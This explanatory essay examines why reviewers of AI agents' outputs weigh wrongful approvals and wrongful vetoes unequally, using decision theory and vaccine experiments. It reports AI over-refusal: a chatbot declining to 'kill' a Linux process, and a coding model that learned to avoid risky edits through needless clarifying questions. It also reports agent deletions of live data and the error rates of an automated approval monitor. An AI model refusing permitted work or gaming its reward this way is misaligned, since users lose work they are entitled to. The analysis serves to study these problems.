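# Asymmetric risk aversion in approve-or-veto decisions on AI outputs

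## What an approve-or-veto decision is and the two ways it goes wrong

An approve-or-veto decision is a choice about whether to let something that somebody else has made or proposed go ahead. Drug regulators and loan officers make such decisions as part of their jobs. Now that AI systems write code and operate computers, many more people make them, sometimes dozens of times a day, because a common safeguard is to have a person review the systems' output before it takes effect. The reviewer can also be a second AI model. Reviewers can approve a bad output or block a good one. They often give these two errors unequal weight, which is called asymmetric risk aversion.

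*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, describes a small case involving the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An agent is a model that carries out tasks itself, for example by running commands and editing files. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project in which programmers try out changes). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

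By default, Claude Code originally stopped before a command like this and asked for approval. The user could approve or veto the command, and there were two possible states of the world.

| | The deletion would do harm | The deletion would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Wrongful approval: colleagues lose work they still needed | Correct approval: the clutter is gone |
| **Reviewer vetoes** | Correct veto: the work survives | Wrongful veto: the clutter stays, or someone clears it by hand |

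A wrongful approval lets through an output the reviewer should have blocked, and a wrongful veto blocks one the reviewer should have let through. "Wrongful" describes how things turned out, not how well the reviewer reasoned. A reviewer who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk for a good reason and is unlucky has made a wrongful approval but not a bad decision.

For a given ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, a reviewer can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other. Anthropic's engineers faced this trade-off when they built a model to replace the human reviewer. Its first stage is a fast filter told to err on the side of blocking. That filter alone blocked 8.5% of a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter has flagged, cut the wrongful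 vetoes to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. On the ordinary work, the second stage reduced needless blocks from about 850 to about 40. Whether that was worth the extra misses depends on how much harm a miss does. Anthropic thought it was, and since 14 August 2026 the model has been the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

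### Why one error is easier to see

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs a large community for people learning data science, lost the live database behind his courses to a coding agent. Nolan (2026) reported the incident in Fortune, in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, and Grigorev described it in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He had switched off the permission prompts, so he gave the crucial approval in conversation. The agent had been deleting leftover resources one at a time and proposed to destroy everything with a single command. Grigorev agreed because he had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile unpacked his live site's configuration records into its working folder. The command deleted the database and its nightly backups, but Amazon's cloud support recovered a hidden copy a day later.

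There is a record of what that error destroyed, what the agent proposed, and who approved it. Grigorev does not blame the agent for running a command that he had approved. Other people also tend to blame whoever was in charge. Nolan reports that when Amazon's cloud service had an outage after engineers had let the company's own coding tool make changes, Amazon called it a "user error". According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, after another agent's clean-up job wiped 48,218 live files, commenters on the developer's since-deleted Reddit post mostly mocked him for keeping no backup.

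If the configuration records had been where Grigorev believed they were, the command would have been safe and refusing it would have been a wrongful veto. The only harm would have been some tedious one-by-one deletion, and the press would not have covered it. A wrongful veto usually leaves no trace except undone work, and nobody can point to the good the blocked output would have done. Records of these decisions also show outcomes only for approved cases. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

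One exception is in the same story. Early on, the agent advised Grigorev to set up his new project separately from the old one, and he turned the advice down to save money. His rejection of a good output helped cause the disaster, and we know about it only because the disaster happened.

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have made this argument about drug approval for decades. In *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, the think tank NCPA sets out the views of Henry Miller, a fellow at the Hoover Institution. He points out that approving a harmful drug brings press attacks and congressional investigations, while failing to approve a good one usually goes unnoticed. Both mistakes hurt the public. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website hostile to the agency, adds that officials did face some criticism for withholding drugs when the patients were organised and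 vocal, as people with AIDS were. So a wrongful veto stays invisible only as long as the people it harms don't know about it or can't make themselves heard.

### Justified and excessive caution

Frequent vetoes can be justified, because a wrongful approval often does far more harm than a wrongful veto. Anthropic graded agents' actions in real sessions on a severity scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A wrongful veto by its automated reviewer typically causes one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another route. When the harms are this unequal, it is worth blocking several harmless deletions to stop one ruinous one. A reviewer's approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which they still approve, should be low in such cases.

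Caution becomes excessive when it comes from costs that fall on the reviewer and differ from the costs to everyone else. One way to tell these costs apart is to ask whether they would remain if somebody else had made the decision. Lost branches would still be lost, but the reviewer would not face a reprimand or a guilty conscience. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) discuss some students' reluctance to give an imaginary child a vaccine that is safer than the disease. They argue that the regret belongs to the decision maker and not to those who die, so using it to justify the deadlier option is "a kind of selfishness".

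Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, think the FDA gives inordinate weight to errors of commission and that its wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse. *Drug Evaluations* describes a system that guards against unsafe approvals and largely ignores the benefits lost when safe, effective drugs stay off the market. Whether these criticisms are right depends on how large those lost benefits are, since a regulator might reject many drugs simply because many are dangerous.

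Blame would not distort reviewers' decisions if organisations punished each error in proportion to the damage it did, but they punish the errors they can see. Reviewers can also have personal reasons to approve rather than veto. Nolan describes companies that push engineers to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight, and an engineer under that pressure is personally worse off for every veto. Grigorev's interests were fairly close to everyone else's, because he ran the site alone and would have borne much of the damage himself, but he still approved the wrong command.

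The number of vetoes alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is too cautious. One also needs to know how likely the harm was and how bad each error would have been.

### What might tilt a reviewer

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm done by not acting. At an approval prompt, "yes" makes something happen and "no" leaves things as they are, so the bias should favour the veto. The distinction between acting and not acting is less clear here, though, because both answers take a keystroke and a reviewer might think of approval as letting the agent act.

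Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People measure both from a reference point, usually the current situation. Relative to that point, a deleted database is a loss, while a task left unfinished because of a veto is only a missed gain. But if a reviewer already counts the task as done, the finished task becomes part of the reference point, and the veto feels like a loss.

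Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to others who can reward or punish the person who made it. It encourages vetoes when those others hear only about accidents, and approvals when they count finished work.

Automation bias and approval fatigue also make reviewers more likely to approve. Reviewers with automation bias accept automated recommendations without checking them enough. Reviewers with approval fatigue pay less attention as approval requests pile up, which Anthropic gives as a reason for replacing the prompts. Either can affect a reviewer who has no view about which error is worse.

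### How a judgement becomes training

A reviewer's decision on one output can also affect later ones, because developers record such decisions and train models on them. Approval data are the recorded approvals, vetoes, ratings or preferences that developers use this way. Since 24 April 2026, for example, GitHub has trained its models on the outputs that individual users of its Copilot assistant accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out.

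The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026) describes in a textbook of the same name. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. People then judge its outputs with a thumb up or down, a score from one to five, or, most commonly, a choice between two answers to the same request. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any piece of text with a single number for how good it is. In the reinforcement learning step, the first model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a proxy for what users want. If the people who supplied the judgements consistently marked down anything that looked risky, the reward model can learn to do the same.

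Some companies skip the reward model and turn approvals into rewards directly. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how this works for a feature that suggests code as a programmer types. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

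0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does better by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. That was the purpose, since unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration. But the sum contains no term for how good a rejected suggestion was. If programmers turned down useful code out of excessive caution, *p* would fall and the model would learn to hold that code back.

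A chatbot holds back by refusing a user's request. Refusing is right when the request is dangerous. Over-refusal is when the model refuses requests it should have fulfilled, which makes it a wrongful veto issued by the model itself. Lambert gives a well-known kind of example from 2023, in which a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model declines to help harm processes "or any other living being". An agent can also be too cautious without refusing anything. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, found that their coding model had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. The team noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

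### Two links to test

The worry that reviewers' caution makes AI systems timid combines two claims. The first is that reviewers veto more outputs than the actual harms justify. The second is that these excess vetoes, through the approval data, make the models too cautious.

Either link can hold without the other. Jackson and colleagues attribute the needless questions to a quirk in their reward function, and they don't suggest that users had been vetoing good edits. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame over-refusal on the training method itself. He points to the guidelines that developers wrote for their data, which set the balance they wanted between safety and other abilities, and to standing instructions and separate safety filters added at deployment. A model that refuses too much is therefore weak evidence that the people who judged its outputs were timid. Nor do cautious reviewers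 necessarily produce a cautious model, since a developer can correct for their caution or not train on their decisions. And if automation bias and approval fatigue are the stronger forces, the first link fails because reviewers approve too readily. A model trained on their decisions would then be more likely to learn recklessness than caution.

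## What decision theory predicts about a reviewer's threshold

Decision theory studies how someone should choose, given their beliefs and what is at stake. A reviewer's choice depends on the loss from a wrongful veto (C_V), the loss from a wrongful approval (C_A), and the probability *p* that the output would do harm. Each loss measures how much worse an error is than the correct decision would have been, so correct decisions have zero loss.

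Approval is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p*C_A. A veto is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)C_V. A reviewer who wants the smaller expected loss should approve when

*p*C_A ≤ (1 − *p*)C_V,

which rearranges to

*p* ≤ C_V / (C_V + C_A).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. If a wrongful veto carries a loss of 1 and a wrongful approval a loss of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. The reviewer should approve an output with a 19% chance of doing harm and veto one with a 21% chance.

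The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Costs of 1,000 and 4,000 give the same 0.20, so high stakes justify more caution only when they raise the cost of a wrongful approval proportionally more than the cost of a wrongful veto. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.50, and a wrongful approval that costs 99 times as much as a wrongful veto gives 0.01. A ratio that high is plausible when an approval could lead to the loss of a live database and a veto only makes the agent retry once.

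### How private costs lower it

Suppose the reviewer's organisation reprimands people for wrongful approvals and never hears about wrongful vetoes. The reviewer cares about the organisation's losses as much as it does, but also expects a personal loss of 5 for each wrongful approval. For the reviewer, C_A is therefore 9, and the threshold falls to 0.10.

Suppose a reviewer has 100 outputs to judge, each with a 15% chance of doing harm. If the reviewer approves them all, about 15 do harm, and the organisation loses 15 × 4 = 60. If the reviewer vetoes them all, the organisation loses the benefit of about 85 harmless outputs, a loss of 85. The organisation is therefore better off by 25 if everything is approved. But the reviewer counts each wrongful approval as a loss of 9, which brings the total for approving to 135, against 85 for vetoing, so the reviewer vetoes everything. The reviewer's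 private loss from wrongful approvals is enough to produce this bad result, even when the reviewer judges the risk correctly and reasons without error.

Blame adds a large loss in the example because every output has a chance of harm between the two thresholds. Outside that band, blame doesn't change the reviewer's decisions. With or without it, the reviewer approves an output with a 3% chance of harm and vetoes one with a 40% chance. Suppose instead that the chances of harm are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that only ten outputs in every hundred fall in the band. The organisation's lowest possible expected loss is then 40 per hundred outputs, and its expected loss with the blamed reviewer is 42.5. Even a reviewer with a strong asymmetry can add little to the loss if most outputs fall outside the band.

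An extra loss of 1.25 to the reviewer for each wrongful veto would cancel the effect of the blame. The reviewer's losses would then be 2.25 for a wrongful veto and 9 for a wrongful approval, a ratio of one to four, and the threshold would return to 0.20.

Loss aversion can lower the threshold even if the reviewer faces no blame. Relative to the status quo, approving a harmless output gains 1, approving a harmful one loses 4, and a veto changes nothing. If the reviewer gives losses twice the weight of gains, the 4 counts as 8. Approval is then worthwhile only when 1 − *p* is at least 8*p*, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11.

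The effect disappears if the reviewer already counts the task as done. Relative to that reference point, a veto is a loss of 1 and approving a harmful output is a loss of 5. Doubling the weight on losses doubles both, so the threshold returns to 0.20. Omission bias, if reviewers have it in this setting, would act more simply, by adding weight to any harm that follows from an approval.

### When an AI advises the reviewer

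Many reviewers get advice, for instance from a second model that flags suspicious outputs. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model what happens when ignoring such advice is personally risky. One of their main examples is a judge who uses an algorithm to help decide whether to release or jail a defendant before trial. Releasing, which they call the "risky" option, corresponds to approval, and jailing, the "safe" option, corresponds to a veto. A "safe" recommendation is therefore advice to veto, not a claim that the output is safe.

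The model has two parties, a designer and a decision maker. The designer, such as the court system, chooses the rule the algorithm uses to turn its information into a recommendation. The decision maker sees the recommendation, combines it with information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court, and decides. Both parties agree on how bad each error is, except that the decision maker incurs an additional loss for an error made against the recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and turns out to be wrong is in more trouble than one who makes the same mistake while following it.

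Advice ought to affect a reviewer's decision only by changing *p*, the estimated probability of harm. In this model it also changes the threshold to which the reviewer compares *p*. Write B_A for the extra cost of a wrongful approval against advice to veto, and B_V for the extra cost of a wrongful veto against advice to approve. The thresholds are

- after advice to veto: C_V / (C_V + C_A + B_A)
- after advice to approve: (C_V + B_V) / (C_V + B_V + C_A)

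With the losses of 1 and 4 from before, an extra 5 for approving against advice gives a threshold of 1/10, or 0.10, and an extra 3 for vetoing against advice gives 4/8, or 0.50. Suppose *p* is the probability of harm after the reviewer has taken the AI's advice into account. If *p* is 15% and the AI advised a veto, the reviewer vetoes an output they should have approved. If *p* is 40% and the AI advised approval, the reviewer approves an output they should have vetoed. The same reviewer is too strict in the first case and too lax in the second, with no change in character or attention. An observer who saw only the outputs the AI flagged would call this reviewer timid, while one who saw only the others might diagnose automation bias.

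McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such costs, one of which is institutional. Doctors accused of malpractice have to show that they followed accepted practice, and a manager who hired someone unsuitable can explain the decision more easily if the pre-employment test was positive. They expect these penalties to be lopsided. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but will rarely face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may never face scrutiny, since nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released. The selective labels problem is therefore also a reason why B_A would be larger than B_V.

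The other reason is loss aversion, if the reviewer measures losses against the result of following the advice. If losses count double, the extra costs equal the original ones, so B_A is 4 and B_V is 1. The threshold is then 0.11 after advice to veto and 0.33 after advice to approve. Loss aversion can therefore make a reviewer too permissive after advice to approve, although it seemed to encourage caution when the reviewer worked alone.

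Whatever their origin, the extra costs make people follow advice more than they should, so the organisation loses the benefit of what the reviewer knows and the algorithm does not. The damage is greatest when the reviewer is unsure, because a reviewer who is certain of the answer runs no risk of error and can ignore the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible way of giving recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving none. But when the reviewer and the organisation disagree about the basic costs of the two errors, pressure to follow the advice can improve decisions by pulling an overcautious reviewer back towards what the organisation wants.

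They also consider a harsher workplace, in which any disagreement with the algorithm has a cost, even when the reviewer turns out to be right. Keep the same costs of 1 and 4, and suppose that disagreeing with advice to veto costs 1.5. Approving a harmless output against that advice then costs the reviewer 1.5, while wrongly vetoing it costs only 1, so the reviewer vetoes an output they know is harmless. This cannot happen in the main model. An organisation that audits every override is closer to the harsher version than one that investigates only overrides that ended badly.

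### Changing the advice instead of the reviewer

If a designer can't remove the extra penalty for overruling a recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing when the algorithm gives one. The algorithm can issue fewer of the recommendations that carry this penalty, and it can withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain.

If approving an output against advice to veto carries an extra penalty for the reviewer, the algorithm should advise a veto only at a somewhat higher level of risk than it otherwise would. Fewer outputs then carry the advice that distorts the reviewer's decision, and those that do are more dangerous on average, so following the advice is more often right. However, advice to approve now covers some riskier outputs, which makes it a little less informative. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the shift has a net benefit when the extra penalties are small, but note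 that in unusual cases the best adjustment goes the other way.

Withholding a recommendation helps in two ways. The reviewer can infer that the risk is neither clearly high nor clearly low, and has no recommendation to contradict. As long as errors made without a recommendation carry no extra penalty, the reviewer returns to the correct threshold of 0.20 in the cases where the reviewer's own information is most useful.

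A simple example in the paper makes it possible to compare the sizes of these gains. Every output has two danger scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reviewer sees one and the algorithm sees the other, and the output is harmful if they add up to 1 or more. A reviewer working alone who sees a score of 0.15 therefore faces a 15% chance of harm. With costs of 1 and 4, the formulas give these expected losses to the organisation per hundred outputs:

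| Advice the reviewer gets | No extra cost | Extra cost of 5 for approving against advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Approve or veto, split at the midpoint of the algorithm's score | 20.00 | 20.63 |
| Approve or veto, split at the best point | 20.00 | 20.61 |
| Approve, veto or silence, split at the best points | 13.33 | 13.60 |

Advice halves the loss, and the extra cost reverses very little of that gain. Moving the point at which the algorithm advises a veto barely reduces the loss further. Letting the algorithm give no advice cuts the loss by a third, but this option helps a reviewer with no extra cost almost as much, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the information that a third message adds. The distortion in this example is therefore small. But half of the outputs in the example are harmful, which is far from the usual situation when a person approves a coding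 agent's commands, and the paper's general results allow for much worse distortion.

Silence matters more when the algorithm shows a risk score and the reviewer reads a recommendation into it. In another of the paper's examples, the two errors are equally costly, so the correct threshold is 0.50, and the chance of harm is the average of the reviewer's score and the algorithm's. Suppose approving against the implied advice adds a cost twice that of either error. An output with a displayed risk of 49% seems to come with advice to approve, and the reviewer, who also considers their own score, approves 52% of such outputs. At 51%, the implied advice is to veto, and the reviewer approves none of the outputs when they should approve 48%.

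If the algorithm hides scores close to 50%, the reviewer treats them all as 50% and approves half, which is nearly right for all of them. A reviewer who doesn't fear contradicting the algorithm would do slightly worse without the scores, since hiding them only removes information. A reviewer who does fear it would do better, because removing the abrupt change at 50% helps more than the lost information hurts.

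Some experimental evidence supports tailoring advice to the person who gets it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran an online hiring game in which each participant decided on 25 imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and on a personality type. The participant knew only the job, and the algorithm had data only on the personality type. They randomly assigned participants to different recommendation rules. The most successful rule was built on the assumption that people would follow advice only where they were uncertain themselves. Participants who had its help hired better than those without advice, those who received the algorithm's best guess, and the best algorithm alone.

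That is a good result by the standards of the field. The same paper cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles comparing people alone, algorithms alone and the two together. The combination did best in only 16. But the hiring game did not measure what people stand to lose by contradicting an algorithm, so it supports designing advice around people's responses, but not the claim that blame distorts those responses.

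### A reviewer who would rather the AI were wrong

A reviewer might also see the AI as a rival. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) describes a decision maker who wants to be right but would also prefer the AI to be wrong, whatever they decide and whatever the truth is. An AI error shows their superiority when they are right and lets them share the blame when they are wrong.

In the model, the decision maker's payoff is 1 if both they and the AI are right and −1 if both are wrong. It is at least 1 if only the decision maker is right, and −1 or less if only the decision maker is wrong. The AI always reports its findings honestly. Unlike in the earlier examples, a wrongful approval is no worse in itself than a wrongful veto, and the payoff for a mistake depends on whether the AI made it too.

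Suppose that 60% of outputs are harmless and that the reviewer judges outputs correctly 80% of the time. A right decision scores 1, whether or not the AI agrees. A wrong decision scores −1 if the AI is also wrong and −3 if the reviewer is wrong alone. The AI flags an output as harmful, and the reviewer thinks it is harmless. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the odds are two to one that the output is harmless. Approving it gives the reviewer a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of −3, an average of −1/3. Vetoing it gives a two-thirds chance of −1 and a one-third chance of 1, which also averages −1/3, so the reviewer is indifferent between approving and vetoing.

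If the AI becomes any more accurate, the reviewer will veto every flagged output, including those they still believe are probably harmless. The share of correct decisions then drops from 81% to 75%, because the reviewer's own judgement no longer affects the decision.

A reviewer who cares more about getting credit than about avoiding blame errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer assigns a utility of 3 to being right when the AI is wrong and −1 to being wrong when the AI is right. A small improvement that takes the reviewer's own accuracy past 75% then makes them ignore the AI altogether, and the share of correct decisions again falls from 81% to 75%. They now veto outputs that the AI has cleared and that are probably harmless, for the chance of catching a danger it missed.

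On shared blame, this model agrees with McLaughlin and Spiess's. Being "wrong alone" is the same as making an error against advice, and in both models fear of it makes people defer too much. But in McLaughlin and Spiess's model nobody gains personally from proving an algorithm wrong, so the reviewer never overrules it too often. Lagziel and Tsodikovich's reviewer does so whenever credit for being right alone outweighs the penalty for being wrong alone by enough. Which model fits better probably depends on the workplace. Someone who clears hundreds of routine outputs a day has little credit to gain from overruling the algorithm, while a senior specialist whose status rests on seeing what software misses might gain a lot.

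The proposed remedies differ too. Lagziel and Tsodikovich propose changing the reviewer's liability for errors or reward for correct decisions, while leaving the AI's reports as they are. In their model, the sudden drops disappear when the bonus for being right alone equals the additional penalty for being wrong alone. McLaughlin and Spiess take the reviewer's incentives as given and change the advice. An employer that sets its own disciplinary rules could use either remedy, but a software company selling a review tool to hospitals controls only the advice.

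### What the models leave open

All of this arithmetic uses assumed costs. It predicts what a reviewer with a private blame cost of 5 would do, but it is not evidence that any reviewer has such a cost or that 5 is realistic. The threshold varies considerably with the size of the blame cost. With the original costs of 1 and 4, a blame cost of 1 lowers the threshold only from 0.20 to 0.17, while a blame cost of 15 lowers it to 0.05.

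McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's work on bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. Lagziel and Tsodikovich cite a study of tennis umpires in which Almog and colleagues estimated the psychological cost of being overruled by an AI. Both findings make private costs more plausible, but judges and umpires work in public under unusual scrutiny, and a programmer answering permission prompts at a desk might care much less about such costs.

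An observer also cannot infer the cause of a reviewer's threshold from the threshold alone. A threshold of 0.10 could come from a blame penalty of 5, or from a reviewer who does not fear blame but gives harm 2.25 times its proper weight. It could also be exactly right, if a wrongful approval really causes the organisation a loss of 9 and the outsider who estimated 4 was mistaken. Protecting the reviewer from blame would help only in the first case.

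A reviewer can also have the correct threshold but the wrong probabilities. Someone with a threshold of 0.20 who believes that every risk is twice its true size will veto anything with a true risk above 10%, just as the blamed reviewer does. Both pairs of theorists mostly exclude this possibility by assuming that people combine their own information with the AI's as probability theory requires, although McLaughlin and Spiess mention misreading the advice as a possible extension. The assumption is doubtful, because a management scientist whom Krass interviewed for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy said that people who use classification algorithms consistently depart from it. To distinguish a low threshold from an overestimated risk, a researcher would need to ask reviewers how likely they think the harm is, as well as whether they approve.

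## Experiments on omission bias and loss aversion

An experimenter can tell people exactly how likely each harm is, but a reviewer at work rarely knows the odds. If people who know the odds still refuse the safer action, they are probably not just overestimating its risk. Psychologists have often used imaginary vaccines in these experiments. The choice resembles a reviewer's because acting might cause harm, but not acting might cause more.

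### Vaccines that are safer than the disease

In the first of Ritov and Baron's 1990 experiments, 53 students read about a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Anyone who wants fewer children to die should accept a rate of up to 9 per 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high. Another 57% gave a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths from the vaccine.

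Some of the students objected to compulsion itself, but a second experiment also asked 28 students about vaccinating a child of their own. On average they would do so only if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000, and their limit for a compulsory programme was nearly the same. Someone with a limit of 5.5 treats a death from the vaccine as about 1.8 times as bad as a death from the disease. If a reviewer gave the same extra weight to harm from approvals, an approval threshold of 0.20 would fall to about 0.12.

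The reluctance mostly concerned deaths that would not otherwise have happened. When the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% of the students in the first experiment accepted the maximum rate of 9. In the second experiment, the average limit rose to about 7 when vaccinated children died because the vaccine had failed to protect them. A reviewer with the same attitude would worry less about approving a patch that fails to fix a bug than about approving one that introduces an equally damaging new bug.

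Ritov and Baron also tested how people react to information they know they cannot get. In one version, students read that 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, but that no available test could identify them. The overall risk was the same as before, so this fact was useless for the decision. The average limit for one's own child still fell from about 5.5 to 4.4. It fell further, to 3.2, when the students read that the danger came from a chemical in the child's body. Reading that some children had an unidentifiable susceptibility to the flu had no such effect. In a later experiment, a higher death rate within the risk group did not make students more reluctant, which suggests that they were not assuming the worst about their own child.

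Reviewers of AI outputs often know about dangers they can't locate. Suppose a reviewer has already accounted for the 2% of a model's summaries that contain an invented quotation. A notice that explains how these inventions arise, but not how to spot them, gives the reviewer no reason to veto more summaries. But reviewers will veto more anyway if they react to the notice as people did to the chemical.

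In a pilot study, several people explained their reluctance in terms of responsibility. "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine," one wrote.

*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) looked for the same bias among parents making real decisions about whooping cough (pertussis) vaccination. The researchers sent questionnaires to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused it for their children or said they would. These parents were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias on separate test questions, even after the researchers accounted for those beliefs.

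So mistaken beliefs about risk do not seem to explain all of the refusals. But the magazine's readers may have been unusually interested in the controversy, and parents who had already refused the vaccine had a motive to adopt a principle that excused them. A later study of parents, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, also linked stronger omission bias to a lower priority for vaccination, and connected this to the blame parents expected to deserve for side effects. Like the earlier survey, it cannot show that the bias came before the reluctance to vaccinate.

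### Separating inaction from the status quo and from losses

Someone who refuses a vaccine might dislike taking action, prefer to keep things as they are, or weigh losses more heavily than gains. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated the first two motives by inventing cases in which things change unless somebody acts.

In one story, an investment manager asks Frank whether he objects to switching his shares to another company. Frank does not object, and later learns he would have been $1,200 better off with his old shares. Henry gets the same question, objects, keeps his old shares, and misses out on the same amount. Frank's situation changed although he did nothing, while Henry had to act to keep his the same. Twenty students ranked how bad the people in five such sets of stories would feel. Fourteen of them usually thought the person in Henry's position would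 feel worse, and four usually thought the opposite.

In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 50 students to choose between two options, such as two insurance policies or two sets of library rules. They varied which option was already in force and, separately, which one would result if the student did nothing. When students reversed their choice because a different option now required action, they favoured inaction 72% of the time. When they reversed it because a different option was already in force, they favoured the existing option only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

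Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, tested whether people dislike harmful acts because they pay more attention to the effects of acts than to the effects of omissions. If so, the preference for inaction should be stronger when every option is worse than the status quo. In one questionnaire, people rated the decision to switch pension funds. Returns of 8% and 9% next year are both gains if the current fund pays 7%, and both losses if it pays 10%. The preference for inaction was no greater for losses than for gains. People did judge an act more harshly when it led to the worse of the two results, whether both were gains or both were losses.

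Loss aversion could still explain the vaccine results if people measure losses against what would happen if they did nothing. From that reference point, deaths from the vaccine are losses and the deaths it prevents are gains. Someone who gives losses more weight will then demand a vaccine much safer than the disease. But the evidence that people use this reference point was mixed. Loss aversion also cannot explain why some people refuse to accept any risk from the vaccine, unless they give the lives it saves no weight. Baron and Ritov think a simple rule against causing harm accounts for most of their results, though not for the general preference for inaction that appeared in some experiments.

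At an approval prompt, all three motives usually favour the veto, because it stops the action, leaves things as they are and takes nothing away from anyone. We therefore can't tell from a record of a reviewer's vetoes which motive led to them.

Omission bias and loss aversion can lead to different decisions if an agent will delete some old branches in ten minutes unless somebody objects. A veto would preserve the current situation, but the reviewer has to act to make that happen. In Ritov and Baron's third experiment, 25 students first chose between two options and later learned that one of them would replace the other unless they objected. They let the change go ahead in 27% of the cases where it would take away their preferred option, but objected in only 10% of the cases where it would give them that option. Omission bias could therefore cause wrongful approvals when approval is the default.

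Ritov and Baron suggest requiring a decision either way as a remedy, and a prompt that waits for a yes or a no already does this. In the 1994 experiments, 89 people rated decisions about cholesterol medication. When they would keep getting their current drug unless they asked for another, they tended to rate doing nothing more highly than switching, even when the result was the same. When they had to choose explicitly between staying and switching, they showed no clear preference for staying. The 1992 experiment, however, found a modest preference for the existing option when both choices required action. A reviewer who must press one of two keys may therefore be less biased towards the veto than the vaccine experiments suggest, though a reviewer who thinks of "no" as doing nothing might still have that bias.

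### Regret and knowledge of the outcome

People may also avoid acting because they expect to regret it. In a 1982 study, Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who lost the same amount on the same shares. One had switched to those shares and the other had kept them. About 95% of participants expected the one who had switched to feel more regret (recounted in Connolly and Reb, 2011, *Regret Aversion in Reason-based Choice*).

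Regret of this kind depends on what people find out. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision maker would learn the outcome. In another scenario, a manager could change a production process or leave it alone. When the manager did not know the outcome, people viewed changing the process more favourably than leaving it alone. They reversed this judgement if the manager learned that the other option would have done even better. A possible explanation, from *Probability of regret* (1996), is that people are more inclined to compare the options' outcomes case by case if they expect to learn what each option would have led to.

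Reviewers usually learn what followed an approval but seldom learn what benefits were lost through a veto, so those who want to avoid regret have a reason to veto. Having to justify the decision to others could strengthen this effect. This explanation is an inference from hypothetical cases, but it fits the experiments better than the idea that people simply dislike acting.

Organisations could make the feedback less one-sided by running a sample of vetoed outputs on a copy of the system and telling reviewers the results, but reviewers might not want to know. Connolly and Reb describe an experiment in which subtle cues made some people think about regret over bad outcomes. These people turned down information about how the options they had rejected would have done, so they learned less about the task and earned less. People cued to think about regret over deciding badly accepted the information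 and did better.

People sometimes expect inaction to cause more regret than action. If a football team has been losing, they expect its coach to regret another defeat more after changing nothing than after changing the players. They expect the opposite if the team has been winning. They also expect entrepreneurs to regret losses from inaction more than losses from action. Connolly and Reb explain these reversals by distinguishing regret about the outcome from self-blame for a decision that was hard to justify. On this view, a reviewer whose last ten vetoes turned out to be needless might find another veto harder to justify than an approval, while a reviewer whose agent had just broken something might find an approval harder to justify.

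### Do the effects replicate?

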